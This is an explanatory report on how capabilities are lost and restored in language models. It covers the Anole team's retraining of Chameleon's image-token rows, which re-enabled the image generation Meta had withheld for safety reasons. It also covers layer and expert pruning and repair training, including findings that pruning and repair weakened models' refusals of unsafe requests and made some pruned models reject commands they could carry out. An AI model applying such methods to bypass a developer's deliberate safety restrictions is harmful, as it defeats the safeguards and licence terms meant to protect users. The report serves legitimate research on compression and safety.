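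The first layers of the language model now do what the encoders did. Harwath and colleagues gave the model 1,000 speech recordings, each paired with several different texts and pictures, and compared its internal representations of the sound. Up to layer 12 of 48, these hardly depended on the text and picture, but in later layers they increasingly did. In a second test, the researchers ran the text, picture and sound through the early layers separately and combined them only afterwards. The model answered questions that required both the picture and the sound just as accurately as before.

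These twelve layers also process text, so deleting them to save memory would damage the whole model. Removing only the small input matrices would stop the model from taking in pictures and sound but would leave nearly everything it had learned about them in its layers. Chameleon was released in a similar state, except that the fault was at its output rather than its input.

### Why Meta released Chameleon without image output

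Meta released Chameleon on 18 June 2024 in two sizes, with 7 and 34 billion parameters (Meta, 2024). Meta had trained it on text and image tokens together, and the complete model could take in and produce both text and images. The released versions accepted images but produced only text.

Meta cited unspecified risks as its reason for not releasing Chameleon's image generation model "at this time". It wrote that it had safety-tuned the released models but that "we recognize that risks remain". Meta did not mention model size, and leaving out image generation didn't make the file smaller, because the output layer still had weights for every image token. Chameleon is therefore an early example of a capability withheld for safety reasons, a practice that a later section covers in general.

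The output layer is a large matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the result of its last layer by each row to get a score for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the company had disabled image output. *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, published in ICLR Blogposts by the team that later restored it, reports that the rows for image tokens looked abnormal, "as if noise has been added". The released model could describe pictures correctly, so the team concluded that its layers were intact and that these rows were the problem.

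### How the Anole team restored it

In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) trained only the rows of weights for image tokens. The smaller Chameleon has 8,192 of these rows with 4,096 weights each, or 33.6 million weights in total, which agrees with the team's figure of fewer than 40 million. Training used 5,859 pictures from a public art collection and took about 30 minutes on eight NVIDIA A100 data-center processors. The resulting model, Anole, can draw pictures from descriptions and write illustrated texts such as recipes.

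So little training was enough because the layers before the output matrix had already learned how pictures are composed. The new rows only had to convert the layers' results into the right image tokens. In the most informative test of this explanation, the team trained the rows of the released Chameleon on only four pictures of faces, and the model could then draw camels, dogs, wine glasses and valleys. The four pictures don't show what a camel looks like, so that knowledge must have come from the original weights. This is stronger evidence of restoration than a higher score after training would be, though the team reports it only through sample pictures.

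The released rows may also have kept some of their original content. Four pictures contain at most 4,096 image tokens, so at least half of the model's 8,192 image tokens never occurred as a correct answer during this training. Either the noise left some usable information in the rows for those tokens, or the model can draw recognizable pictures with half of its image vocabulary.

Additional data helped little. With 30,000 pictures, the team saw no noticeable improvement. Another 100,000 improved some details, such as faces, but the model still left out things requested in the prompt. This is consistent with the idea that training the rows gives access to existing knowledge but adds hardly any. Training all the weights with the original settings produced only striped images, perhaps because the small dataset disrupted working layers.

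### How good the restored function is

Chern and colleagues published sample pictures but no benchmark scores, and readers can't tell how many attempts failed for each success. The team also had no access to Meta's internal model, so it could not compare its own model with Meta's. The samples show that image output works again, but not that it works as well as it originally did.

Later papers report scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a generated picture contains the requested objects in the right number, color and position. *Thinking with Generated Images* lists Chameleon 7B at 0.39, presumably for an intact version, since the public one could not generate pictures. A version of Anole with further training scored 0.45 on its first attempt at each picture and 0.48 after criticizing and redrawing it. The further training included many more pictures, so Anole's higher scores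 don't show how much of the function the first half hour of training had restored.

A second group restored image output without repairing the damaged rows. *Orthus* (Kou, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added a new output part to Chameleon 7B that generates each patch of a picture by gradually removing noise, instead of choosing a token from the codebook. The group trained this part and the image input layer, 0.3 billion parameters in all, on 10,000 pictures. This took nine hours on eight A100s, or 18 times as many processor-hours as Anole. After further training of nearly the whole model, Orthus scored 0.58 on GenEval, compared with 0.43 for a Chameleon fine-tuned on the same data. Deleting the rows for image tokens would therefore probably not have prevented outsiders from restoring the function. However, the group had Chameleon's image decoder to build on, and without it they would have had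 to train a decoder or adapt another one.

The restored image function lacks the safeguards that Meta might have added before releasing it. Chern and colleagues warn that they did not train Anole to avoid producing harmful pictures. Meta had safety-tuned the public models, but those models produced only text, and nothing suggests that the tuning carries over to pictures.

### What the license could and could not do

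Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) allows people to modify the model for noncommercial research if they comply with its other terms. One of these forbids them "to enable functionality disabled by Meta" or to help anyone else do so, and Meta's acceptable use policy for Chameleon contains the same ban. On a plain reading, this covers both making Anole and giving it to others, even for research. Chern and colleagues state that Anole's weights follow the same license as Chameleon, so Anole's own license includes the ban.

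Meta can terminate the license of anyone who breaches it, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. This threat matters most to companies and universities, which Meta can identify and which have something to lose. The ban on commercial use also gives businesses a reason to keep Chameleon and its derivatives out of their products. But anyone who has the weights can still run half an hour of training. The license is hard to enforce against anonymous users, and terminating one person's license doesn't remove the copies that others have already downloaded.

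Researchers continued to build on Anole. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a project by Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, trained it to draw the situation after each step of a spatial puzzle. On the most visually complex of three tasks, crossing a frozen lake with holes, it answered 85.6% of the questions correctly, about 7 percentage points more than a version trained to answer directly. Describing the steps in words was less accurate than answering directly on this task, but slightly more accurate than drawing on the two simpler ones. *Zebra-CoT* (2025) trained Anole on more than 182,000 worked solutions with pictures, which raised its accuracy on a 142-problem test from 4.2% to 16.9%. *UniCanvas* (2026) still used a fine-tuned Anole as a comparison model two years after Meta had withheld image generation.

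## Deleting layers and weights, and repairing the model by training

Pruning deletes weights from the language model itself, so it may damage any capability, whereas removing an encoder or a prediction head removes one function and leaves the model's text unchanged. Developers usually train the pruned model to repair the damage. A little training restores fluent text and correctly formatted output, but mathematical ability returns slowly and, after larger cuts, only in part.

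### Three ways to cut a model

The simplest way to shrink a model is to remove whole layers and pass the output of the layer before each gap directly to the layer after it. A developer can also keep every layer but make each one narrower, by deleting some of its attention heads and some rows and columns of its feed-forward weight matrices. A third method is to set the individual weights that seem to matter least to zero, which leaves the matrices the same size.

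Removing or narrowing layers saves memory and time on ordinary hardware. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) removed about 30% of the parameters of LLaVA 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Deleting layers reduced its memory use from 13.2 to 9.4 GiB and its response time from 105 to 81 milliseconds. Narrowing the layers saved about as much memory, but responses took 84 milliseconds because the processor still had to work through every layer in turn.

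Setting scattered weights to zero usually saves no memory or time. Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, ran models pruned this way in llama.cpp on an ordinary processor and measured the same speed and memory use as before pruning. The program stores each zero and multiplies by it like any other number. Some specialized software can skip the zeros, and recent NVIDIA cards can too if two of every four neighboring weights are zero.

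This regular pattern seems to do more damage. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the original LLaMA 7B with half its weights set to zero. Its average score on seven tests fell from 60.0 to 54.1 when the zeros could be anywhere and to 49.0 when they followed the regular pattern, although the researchers used a different method to choose the weights in each case.

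Before repair, deleting layers tends to do more harm than narrowing them. After a 15% cut, LLaVA kept 91% of its average score with narrower layers but only 72% with fewer layers. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that each layer has learned to work with the output of the layer before it, so deleting one gives the next unfamiliar input. Training can correct much of this. After repair, deleting layers gave slightly better results for cuts of up to 30%, while narrowing was generally better from 45% upward.

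Pruning can also produce new small models. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by deleting half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens of text. According to Nema and colleagues, the Minitron method produces better models than training from scratch at the same size. Most of the repairs described below use a tiny fraction as much text.

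### How developers choose the layers

A common way to choose layers is to measure how much each one changes the numbers that pass through it. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call their measure Block Influence. If x is the list of numbers that a layer receives for a token and y is the list it passes on, then

Block Influence = 1 − average of (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average covers all the tokens in a sample of text.

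Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a layer receives (3, 4) and passes on (4, 3). Multiply the lists position by position and add the results to get 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both lists have a vector length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the Block Influence is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A layer that turned (3, 4) into (5, 0) would have a similarity of 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 and a Block Influence of 0.40. The developer would delete the first layer and keep the second. The measure ignores vector length, so a layer that turned (3, 4) into (6, 8) would score zero even though it doubled every number.

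To prune a model, the developer runs it on some sample text, calculates each layer's score and deletes the layers with the lowest scores. This requires no training or labeled data. In the models *FoldGPT* (2024) examined, most of the middle layers had a similarity above 0.9, which means a Block Influence below 0.1. Layers change their input so little because each one adds its result to what it received. In most current designs, the running total grows from layer to layer while each addition stays about the same size, so later additions change the total's direction less.

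The last layer is an exception. Men and colleagues found that deleting it badly harmed Llama 2 7B, mainly because the model lost that layer's feed-forward network, which helps convert the earlier layers' output into a choice of token.

Some tasks may need a layer even if its score is low. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Summaries mostly stayed good, but removing certain layers caused sharp drops in math and programming performance. The positions of these layers varied between models. Block Influence measures only the average change over the sample text, so it can miss a small change that arithmetic depends on.

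Removing layers can harm a model's ability to write summaries far more than its multiple-choice scores, so early results, which came mostly from multiple-choice tests, understated the damage. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of Llama 2 7B, its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7. A method that narrowed the layers by a similar amount reduced the MMLU score to 23.3, roughly the level of guessing, but the summary score only to 11.5.

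### What small models lose with their layers

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured the damage in four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, a size that runs on phones and laptops. They chose the layers by Block Influence and tested six capabilities that matter when a small model controls other software:

- function calling, which means naming the right program function and giving it the right inputs;
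- structured output, which means writing data in JSON that fits a given template;
- following instructions that a program can check, such as formatting rules;
- math, tested on word problems from a benchmark called GSM8K;
- refusing 100 unsafe requests while answering 100 harmless ones;
- knowledge, tested on MMLU questions with four options.

The table shows each model's retention, which is its score before any repair divided by the intact model's score. Figures in brackets are corrected for guessing.

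| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | SmolLM2 1.7B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Math | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.75 (0.39) | 0.80 (0.37) | 0.77 (0.29) | 0.85 (0.64) |
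| Knowledge | 0.76 (−0.05) | 0.57 (0.24) | 0.87 (0.68) | 0.72 (0.09) |

The cuts differ in size because Dhoka and colleagues wanted damage that was visible but still measurable. Removing four layers from Llama had left five of the six capabilities at chance level. Because the cuts differ, the table shows which capabilities fail first in each model but doesn't show which model withstands layer removal best.

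Knowledge looks fairly robust until one allows for guessing. Someone who picks at random among four options gets 25% right. The intact Llama scored only 32% with the prompts used here, so pure guessing would give a retention of 0.25 ÷ 0.32, or 0.78, which is slightly more than the pruned model managed. The corrected figure subtracts the chance score first:

corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) ÷ (intact score − chance)

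Qwen's score fell from 0.58 to about 0.33. Subtracting 0.25 from each leaves 0.33 and 0.08, so Qwen kept about 24% of its measured knowledge. Only SmolLM2 kept most of its measured knowledge. The refusal score needs the same correction, because it averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, so a model that answers everything scores 0.5.

Function calling and math collapsed in all four models, but the order of the other losses is less certain. Dhoka and colleagues measured how closely the four rankings agreed, using a coefficient that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical order. The coefficient was 0.92 for the uncorrected scores and 0.62 after the correction.

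A score of zero for function calling also doesn't show that a model has forgotten what the functions do. After the cut, only 6% of Llama's attempts and none of Qwen's were calls that a program could read. The models had mostly lost the ability to write a call in the right form, so the test could not measure what else they still knew.

Smaller cuts also sometimes damaged the two weakest capabilities, math and function calling. With one layer removed, Llama kept at least 0.75 of every capability except math, which fell to 0.35. Removing four of Qwen's 28 layers eliminated its function calling and nearly all its math.

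Narrowing layers can affect a model differently from deleting them. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) narrowed the feed-forward networks in two Llama 3.2 models. Their scores for math and for predicting text fell, but their scores for following instructions rose, at best to about 175% of the original. When Dhoka and colleagues deleted layers from the smaller of these models, its ability to follow instructions fell to 0.43. A list of the capabilities that pruning damages is therefore reliable only for the kind of pruning that was tested.

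### What a short repair run brings back

Dhoka and colleagues repaired each model by training it on examples of five of the capabilities (all except knowledge) and some general instructions. The model's intact version wrote the answers, and the team kept only outputs that showed the skill, such as a valid function call or a correct final result. This left up to 1,000 examples of each kind. The team trained LoRA matrices on all remaining layers, using equal numbers of tokens from each of the six sets.

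| Retention | Function calling, pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million | Math, pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| OLMo | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

A few hundred training steps restored function calling, almost completely in three of the models. Math was the weakest capability in every model after both the shorter and longer runs. The intact Llama solved 47.5% of the word problems, while the pruned and repaired version solved 17.8% after training on a million tokens and about 28% after 4.48 million. Instruction following reached 0.58 to 0.71 after the shorter run and improved little in the longer one. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, which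 is much smaller than the gap between function calling and math. One model, SmolLM2, lost some of its regained function calling with more training.

Most of the Llama and Qwen repairs ran on laptop graphics processors with 8 GB of memory, though the team used larger processors for SmolLM2, OLMo and some of the longer runs.

Which weights were trained also mattered. On Llama, fully training only the last three layers worked about as well as LoRA with the same data. On the other three models, it reduced average retention by 0.05 to 0.18 compared with LoRA, more than any change in the mix of training examples did.

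The longer run's length matches the total number of tokens used in an attempt to plan the repair. The team made 21 short trial runs, totaling 3.48 million tokens, and used the results to calculate how to divide another million tokens among the six kinds of examples. Training on an equal mix for all 4.48 million tokens worked at least as well in every model. The estimates from the trials were particularly inaccurate for math. They suggested that repair could add at most 0.10 to Qwen's math retention and 0.04 to SmolLM2's, but longer training raised retention to 0.29 and 0.34, respectively. A skill that barely improves in a short repair run may therefore still return in a longer one.

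Larger models also recover their accuracy on narrow tasks after modest cuts. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested pruned and repaired Qwen models at Amazon on commands such as "dim the bedroom light to 50". After a 10% cut to the models without mixture-of-experts layers, seven of eight combinations of model and method lost less than 0.6% in accuracy. Larger cuts reduced accuracy sharply, and the models then chose the wrong device or value more often than the wrong kind of action. For example, a pruned model might still try to dim a light but pick the one in the kitchen.

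### Refusals lost by accident

Pruning also unintentionally made the four small models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. They refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe requests in the test before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) offers the likely explanation that refusal depends on a small part of the model, and cites earlier work in which removing as little as 3% of the parameters compromised safety. Its method protects the parts that matter for refusal, and achieved refusal rates up to 50% higher than a comparable method using the same amount of computation.

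Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more dangerous answers. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases and did not judge whether the other answers were harmful. A model that has lost much of its ability to write structured text may also be unable to give useful instructions for anything dangerous.

The risk is greater after repair, when the model is competent again. How often it then refuses requests depends on the training examples. The intact Qwen refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. After training on equal shares of all six kinds of examples, including refusals, the repaired model still refused 52% to 59% of harmless requests. After training on the planned mix, which contained no refusal examples for Qwen, it refused only 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. Anyone who repairs a pruned model with ordinary training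 data may therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing, particularly if they test only its skills.

Pruning can also have the opposite effect, making a model reject commands that it could carry out. In the smart-home tests, an intact Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rejected 7.7% of such commands. After half of the model was removed and the rest repaired, it rejected 56% or 81%, depending on the pruning method. The version that rejected 81% also correctly declined 99.9% of impossible commands, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that contained only those. Zhang and colleagues suggest that declining is easier for a damaged model than naming the right device and setting.

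### What perplexity shows and what it hides

Many pruning studies judge a model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts ordinary text. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard definition. If the text has N tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

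A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 24 would have a perplexity of 24, as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better.

Measured by perplexity, repair can be fast. Nema and colleagues set the smaller half of the weights in Qwen2.5 7B to zero, which raised its perplexity from 12 to 921 and made it useless. They then trained small LoRA matrices for 200 steps, which took about two minutes on a data-center processor. The perplexity fell to 24, still about twice that of the intact model.

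Perplexity is a poor measure of particular skills. Suppose an intact model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.1, so that its perplexity is 10. Pruning destroys a skill that matters for only ten of these tokens, and their probability falls to 0.001. The perplexity rises to 10.5. If repair training then raises the probability of the other 990 tokens from 0.100 to 0.105, the perplexity falls to 9.98, below its original value, even though the skill is still missing. As *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out, common tokens dominate the average, and small improvements elsewhere can cancel a severe but narrow loss.

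Such losses occur in practice. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) summarizes tests in which models pruned in regular patterns lost more than 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while their perplexity remained reasonable. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a pruned model kept much of its ability to classify financial texts but lost most of its ability to answer questions about numbers, and a single perplexity value can't represent both results. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a language model of a common type predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite very low perplexity.

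Perplexity can still reveal general damage, sometimes when a multiple-choice test does not. When Men and colleagues deleted 27% of a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, its perplexity rose from 8 to 41 while its MMLU score stayed at 43. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes another kind of damage that multiple-choice tests miss. A pruned model may pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it when a user asks the same question directly. In these cases the knowledge is still in the model, but too weak to make the right answer its first choice.

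Nema and colleagues checked their compressed models on four other tests. All models with a perplexity below 22 kept more than 97% of their average accuracy. But these tests were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and the repaired Qwen model had a perplexity of 24, just outside that range. The two-minute repair therefore shows that the model could again predict ordinary text, but not that it could do math or call functions.

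### Repairing more than fluency

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether stronger repair could restore a model's ability to do tasks that require writing out a solution. They removed about a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the shortened models on answers written by the intact versions. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B retained on average about 90% of its original performance on classification tests, but only 63% on tests of math, programming and summarizing.

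To make conditions as favorable as possible for math, the team then had the intact models write eight solutions to every training problem in GSM8K, and trained all of the pruned models' remaining weights on these solutions for two rounds. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% intact. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% intact, perhaps partly because its training solutions contained more mistakes. In a separate experiment with general training data, using ten times as many examples improved Qwen's math but not its average over all the written tasks.

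Some of the remaining errors are basic. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly and then calculated that 32 × 6 is 364. On single-digit arithmetic, such as (7 + 5) − 6, the average accuracy of three models fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% with training. The models had to produce only one digit, so the failure can't come from errors that build up over a long answer. The Minitron model with half its layers removed was still poor at these problems even after training on 94 billion tokens, and it kept about half of the original's GSM8K score. NVIDIA reports better results for a version with further training in math, programming and instruction following, so repair can achieve more than these figures show.

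Feng and colleagues tried to restore some of what pruning had removed. They ran the intact and pruned models on the same inputs and subtracted the outputs of their attention heads to find the directions in which the pruned model's outputs were off. They then used training to set how far to shift the output of selected heads in each direction. The correction is a fixed list of numbers for each of these heads, which adds less than 0.05% to the model's size and almost no computing time.

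With half of its weights set to zero, LLaMA 7B averaged 54.1 on seven tests, compared with 60.0 for the intact model. The method raised the average to 58.8, closing about 80% of the gap, while LoRA raised it to 56.3, closing 37%. However, all seven tests use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. A fixed correction is the same for every input, so it can't replace the calculations that the deleted weights performed for each one.

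Huang and colleagues pruned three models that can process pictures. After small cuts, they only needed to retrain the connecting layer, which converts the vision encoder's output for the language model. This brought all three models back to more than 95% of their original performance after the removal of 15% of the parameters. Pruning had done little damage to the language part. With narrower layers, LLaVA's average score fell from 53.7 to 48.8 with the pictures, but only from 40.3 to 38.9 with the text alone. The main problem was that the connecting layer still produced output suited to the unpruned model.

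After cuts of 45% or more, the language part needed training as well. With both parts retrained, the models regained over 80% of their original performance after a 45% cut. A small amount of data can be enough after milder cuts, as training on 5% of the original examples brought performance back above 95%. These percentages are not corrected for guessing. One of the tests has only yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50, while the intact LLaVA scored 87.

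### Whether the capabilities are restored

None of these studies included a control model that had never had the skill, so they can't directly distinguish restoring a skill from learning it anew. The indirect evidence for restoration is strongest for fluency. Nema and colleagues trained on 256 snippets of web text with at most 128 tokens each, fewer than 33,000 tokens in total. That is too little text to teach a model English, and the same training had no measurable effect on unpruned models, so the ability to predict text must have come almost entirely from the weights that remained.

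The retrained connecting layers are also good evidence that features can be restored, because the training left the language model unchanged. The knowledge the models used to answer questions about pictures must still have been in them, apart from what the small connecting layer could learn.

The recovered skill at function calling probably came partly from what remained in the damaged models' weights and partly from the training examples. In the shorter run, the models trained on only about 170,000 tokens of function calls, and their main problem had been the form of the output, which is easy to relearn. But the training examples closely resembled the test, and the intact model had written them, so some of the skill may have come from its answers. Dhoka and colleagues therefore describe the result as recovery on these particular tests and warn that it may overstate recovery on other tasks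 of the same kind.

In some cases the training clearly taught something new. Llama's score for structured output rose to 1.49 times the intact model's score, and to twice the intact model's score with a different mix of examples. Training can't restore an ability the model never had, so at least the gain beyond the intact model's score was new learning. Feng and colleagues repaired LLaMA 7B with 100 examples from a test of yes-or-no questions. It then scored 77.7%, compared with 75.0% for the intact model, which had not received this training. When the team translated some of the learned corrections into words, "yes" and "no" were among the top results. The corrections had apparently taught the model what kind of answer the test required.

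Math is the hardest case to judge. The training problems came from the same benchmark as the test problems, which should have made it easy to learn the skill anew, but the models still scored well below their original levels. This suggests that the deleted layers held some of what the models needed for calculation, or that calculation takes more layers than they had left.

None of these experiments restored the deleted weights themselves. The repaired Llama model, for example, still has 14 layers instead of 16.

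### Repair without the intact model

The four models that Dhoka and colleagues used in their experiments and the larger ones that Shrestha and colleagues pruned are all public, so anyone can download the intact versions. Suppose a developer publishes only the pruned version of a private model. If the developer set individual weights to zero, an outsider can see which weights are zero but not their original values. If the developer removed whole layers, the file may not even show where they were, because developers usually renumber the remaining layers.

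An outsider who lacks the intact model can still restore fluency. Nema and colleagues compared training the model to imitate the intact model's probabilities with ordinary training on the same text, and neither was consistently better. Leaving out the intact model halved the memory needed for training. The outsider cannot use the method by Feng and colleagues, because it requires the intact model's internal values.

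Repair can be much less effective on more demanding tasks without the original model. When Shrestha and colleagues repaired Llama with a public set of questions and answers, its average retention on the written tasks was 32%, compared with 63% when they used the intact model's answers to the same questions. For Qwen's math, the figures were 27% and 33%. An outsider could have another capable open-weight model write the answers, which might work equally well or better. But the skill would then come partly from that model, and the repaired model could differ from the original in its style, its mistakes and what it refuses to do.

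The outsider could also replace the deleted layers with new ones. Men and colleagues did this to Llama 2 7B, using small new networks, and then trained the model again. Its average score rose from 41.2 to 43.2, and its score for summaries rose from 0.7 to 4.9. The intact model scored 47.8 on average and 19.4 for summaries.

Without the original model, the outsider also can't measure its score, which is needed to calculate retention. If the developer hasn't published that score, a low result in math could mean that pruning destroyed the skill or that the original model was never good at math.

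## Deleting experts from mixture-of-experts models

Every token passes through every layer, so deleting a layer affects all text. In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can instead delete experts that many tokens never use. Deleting half the experts can have little effect on one skill, such as programming, while severely damaging another. The developer chooses a sample of text that largely determines which skills survive.

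### Which experts a token uses

A layer's router picks the experts with the highest scores for a token and turns those scores into weights, which usually add up to 1. The layer then adds up the weighted outputs of the chosen experts:

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁(x) is the output of the first chosen expert, and g₁ is its router weight. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total. The router picks eight per layer, so a token uses only 384, but all 6,144 have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones.

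Experts hold most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, so deleting them saves a lot of memory. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, measured the savings on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. At 16 bits per weight, deleting half the experts shrank the model's file from 39.0 to 21.2 GiB, and deleting three quarters shrank it to 12.3 GiB. The smallest version needed 15 GiB of memory to run, which fits on a 16 GB gaming card.

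Deleting an expert also deletes its row in the router. Tokens that would have used it go to the expert with the next-highest score, and the harm depends on how much that expert's output differs from the deleted expert's.

### How REAP chooses

The best-known method for choosing experts is Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning (REAP), which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, developed at the chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary. It works as follows:

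1. The developer runs the intact model on sample text. For models with up to 110 billion parameters, Lasby and colleagues used about two million tokens.
2. Whenever the router picks an expert, the program multiplies the expert's router weight by the size of its output.
3. For each expert, the program averages these products over the tokens that used it.
4. In every layer, the developer deletes the experts with the lowest averages, typically 25% or 50% of them.

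As a formula, the score of expert j is

Sⱼ = (1 ÷ |Xⱼ|) × sum over x in Xⱼ of gⱼ(x) × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖

Xⱼ is the set of sample tokens that used the expert, |Xⱼ| is their number, and ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ is the vector length of the output.

Suppose 1,000 sample tokens use expert A, with a typical weight of 0.1 and an output of length 2, while ten tokens use expert B, with a weight of 0.4 and a length of 5. Multiplying weight by length gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 2.0. A method that counted uses would delete B, but REAP deletes A. REAP therefore tends to keep rarely used specialists, provided that the sample contains some text that uses them. An expert that no sample token uses scores zero and is deleted first.

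The developer doesn't train the model afterwards, and the remaining experts keep their original weights. The table shows average scores in percent for the intact model and for versions with 25% and 50% of the experts deleted.

| Model | Programming | Math | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8, 55.1, 54.1 | 88.7, 88.8, 85.7 | 81.1, 80.4, 71.8 | 72.1, 66.5, 50.3 |
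| GLM-4.5-Air (107 billion parameters) | 58.0, 58.5, 51.5 | 88.2, 87.9, 85.7 | 83.9, 83.1, 75.4 | 74.7, 67.4, 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6, 62.4, 61.9 | – | – | 75.0, 74.8, 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 63.1, 64.0, 62.4 | – | – | 78.0, 77.3, 64.3 |

Deleting experts lowers multiple-choice scores the most, whereas deleting layers left them fairly high and ruined written answers. One reason is that the sample matched the written tasks, with code for the programming tests and math problems for the math tests. That doesn't fully explain the drop, because using general web text as the sample raised multiple-choice scores only slightly. Kimi K2 also got worse at tasks that required using software tools over several turns, scoring 35.5% with all its experts and 16.4% with half of them deleted.

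### Deleting experts or merging them

A developer can also merge similar experts by averaging their weights, which seems less wasteful. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging causes an error that no choice of average can remove. Suppose the router gives experts A and B weights of 0.45 and 0.05 for one token, and 0.05 and 0.45 for another. A merged expert can only supply a fixed blend, such as half A and half B, with a weight of 0.5. The first token needed 0.45A + 0.05B and gets 0.25A + 0.25B, and the second token is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. The smallest possible error is about

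average of (g_A + g_B)² × (r − r̄)² × ‖E_A − E_B‖²

where r is A's share of the combined weight and r̄ is the average of r. The error is zero only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or their outputs are identical. Deleting B, by contrast, affects only the tokens that would have used B, and the router can still weight the remaining experts separately.

The derivation treats the merged expert's output as a fixed blend of the two original outputs, which is only roughly true when weights are averaged. It also assumes that the merged expert receives the sum of both router weights, but REAM, a newer merging method, doesn't add them. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared REAM with REAP on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, using two models with about 30 billion parameters. REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and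 REAM in two. When the number of experts in Qwen3-30B was cut by a quarter, REAP kept 93.6% of the original quality on the two writing tasks and REAM kept 62.5%. Most of the significant losses in writing marketing emails came from broken output, such as invalid JSON or text that never ended.

Merging experts does better than deleting them on multiple-choice tests. When Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, the best merging method scored 54.2% and REAP, which deletes experts, scored 50.3%. They suggest that an averaged expert may be good enough to choose among given answers but not to write one.

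### The sample decides what survives

*AIMER* (2026) clearly shows the sample's influence in a test where REAP removed half the experts of Baidu's ERNIE model. The average programming score was 1.2% with general web text as the sample and 45.7% with programming examples. An equal mixture of the two scored only a little lower, at 43.4%, and gave a slightly better creative-writing score than either sample alone.

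Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, deliberately used a narrow sample, 70% of it programming, to choose which half of the experts to delete from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, rose from 89.0% to 89.6%, but its score on a second programming test fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Its perplexity on general conversation rose from 5.2 to 12.0, even though 30% of the sample was general text.

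The best way to score experts also varied by model. Ranking them by total router weight beat REAP by 12.8 percentage points on Gemma 4 26B A4B, but REAP was better on Qwen3.6. When the complete model could fit in memory at 3 or more bits per weight, storing it in fewer bits was at least as good as deleting experts to reach the same size.

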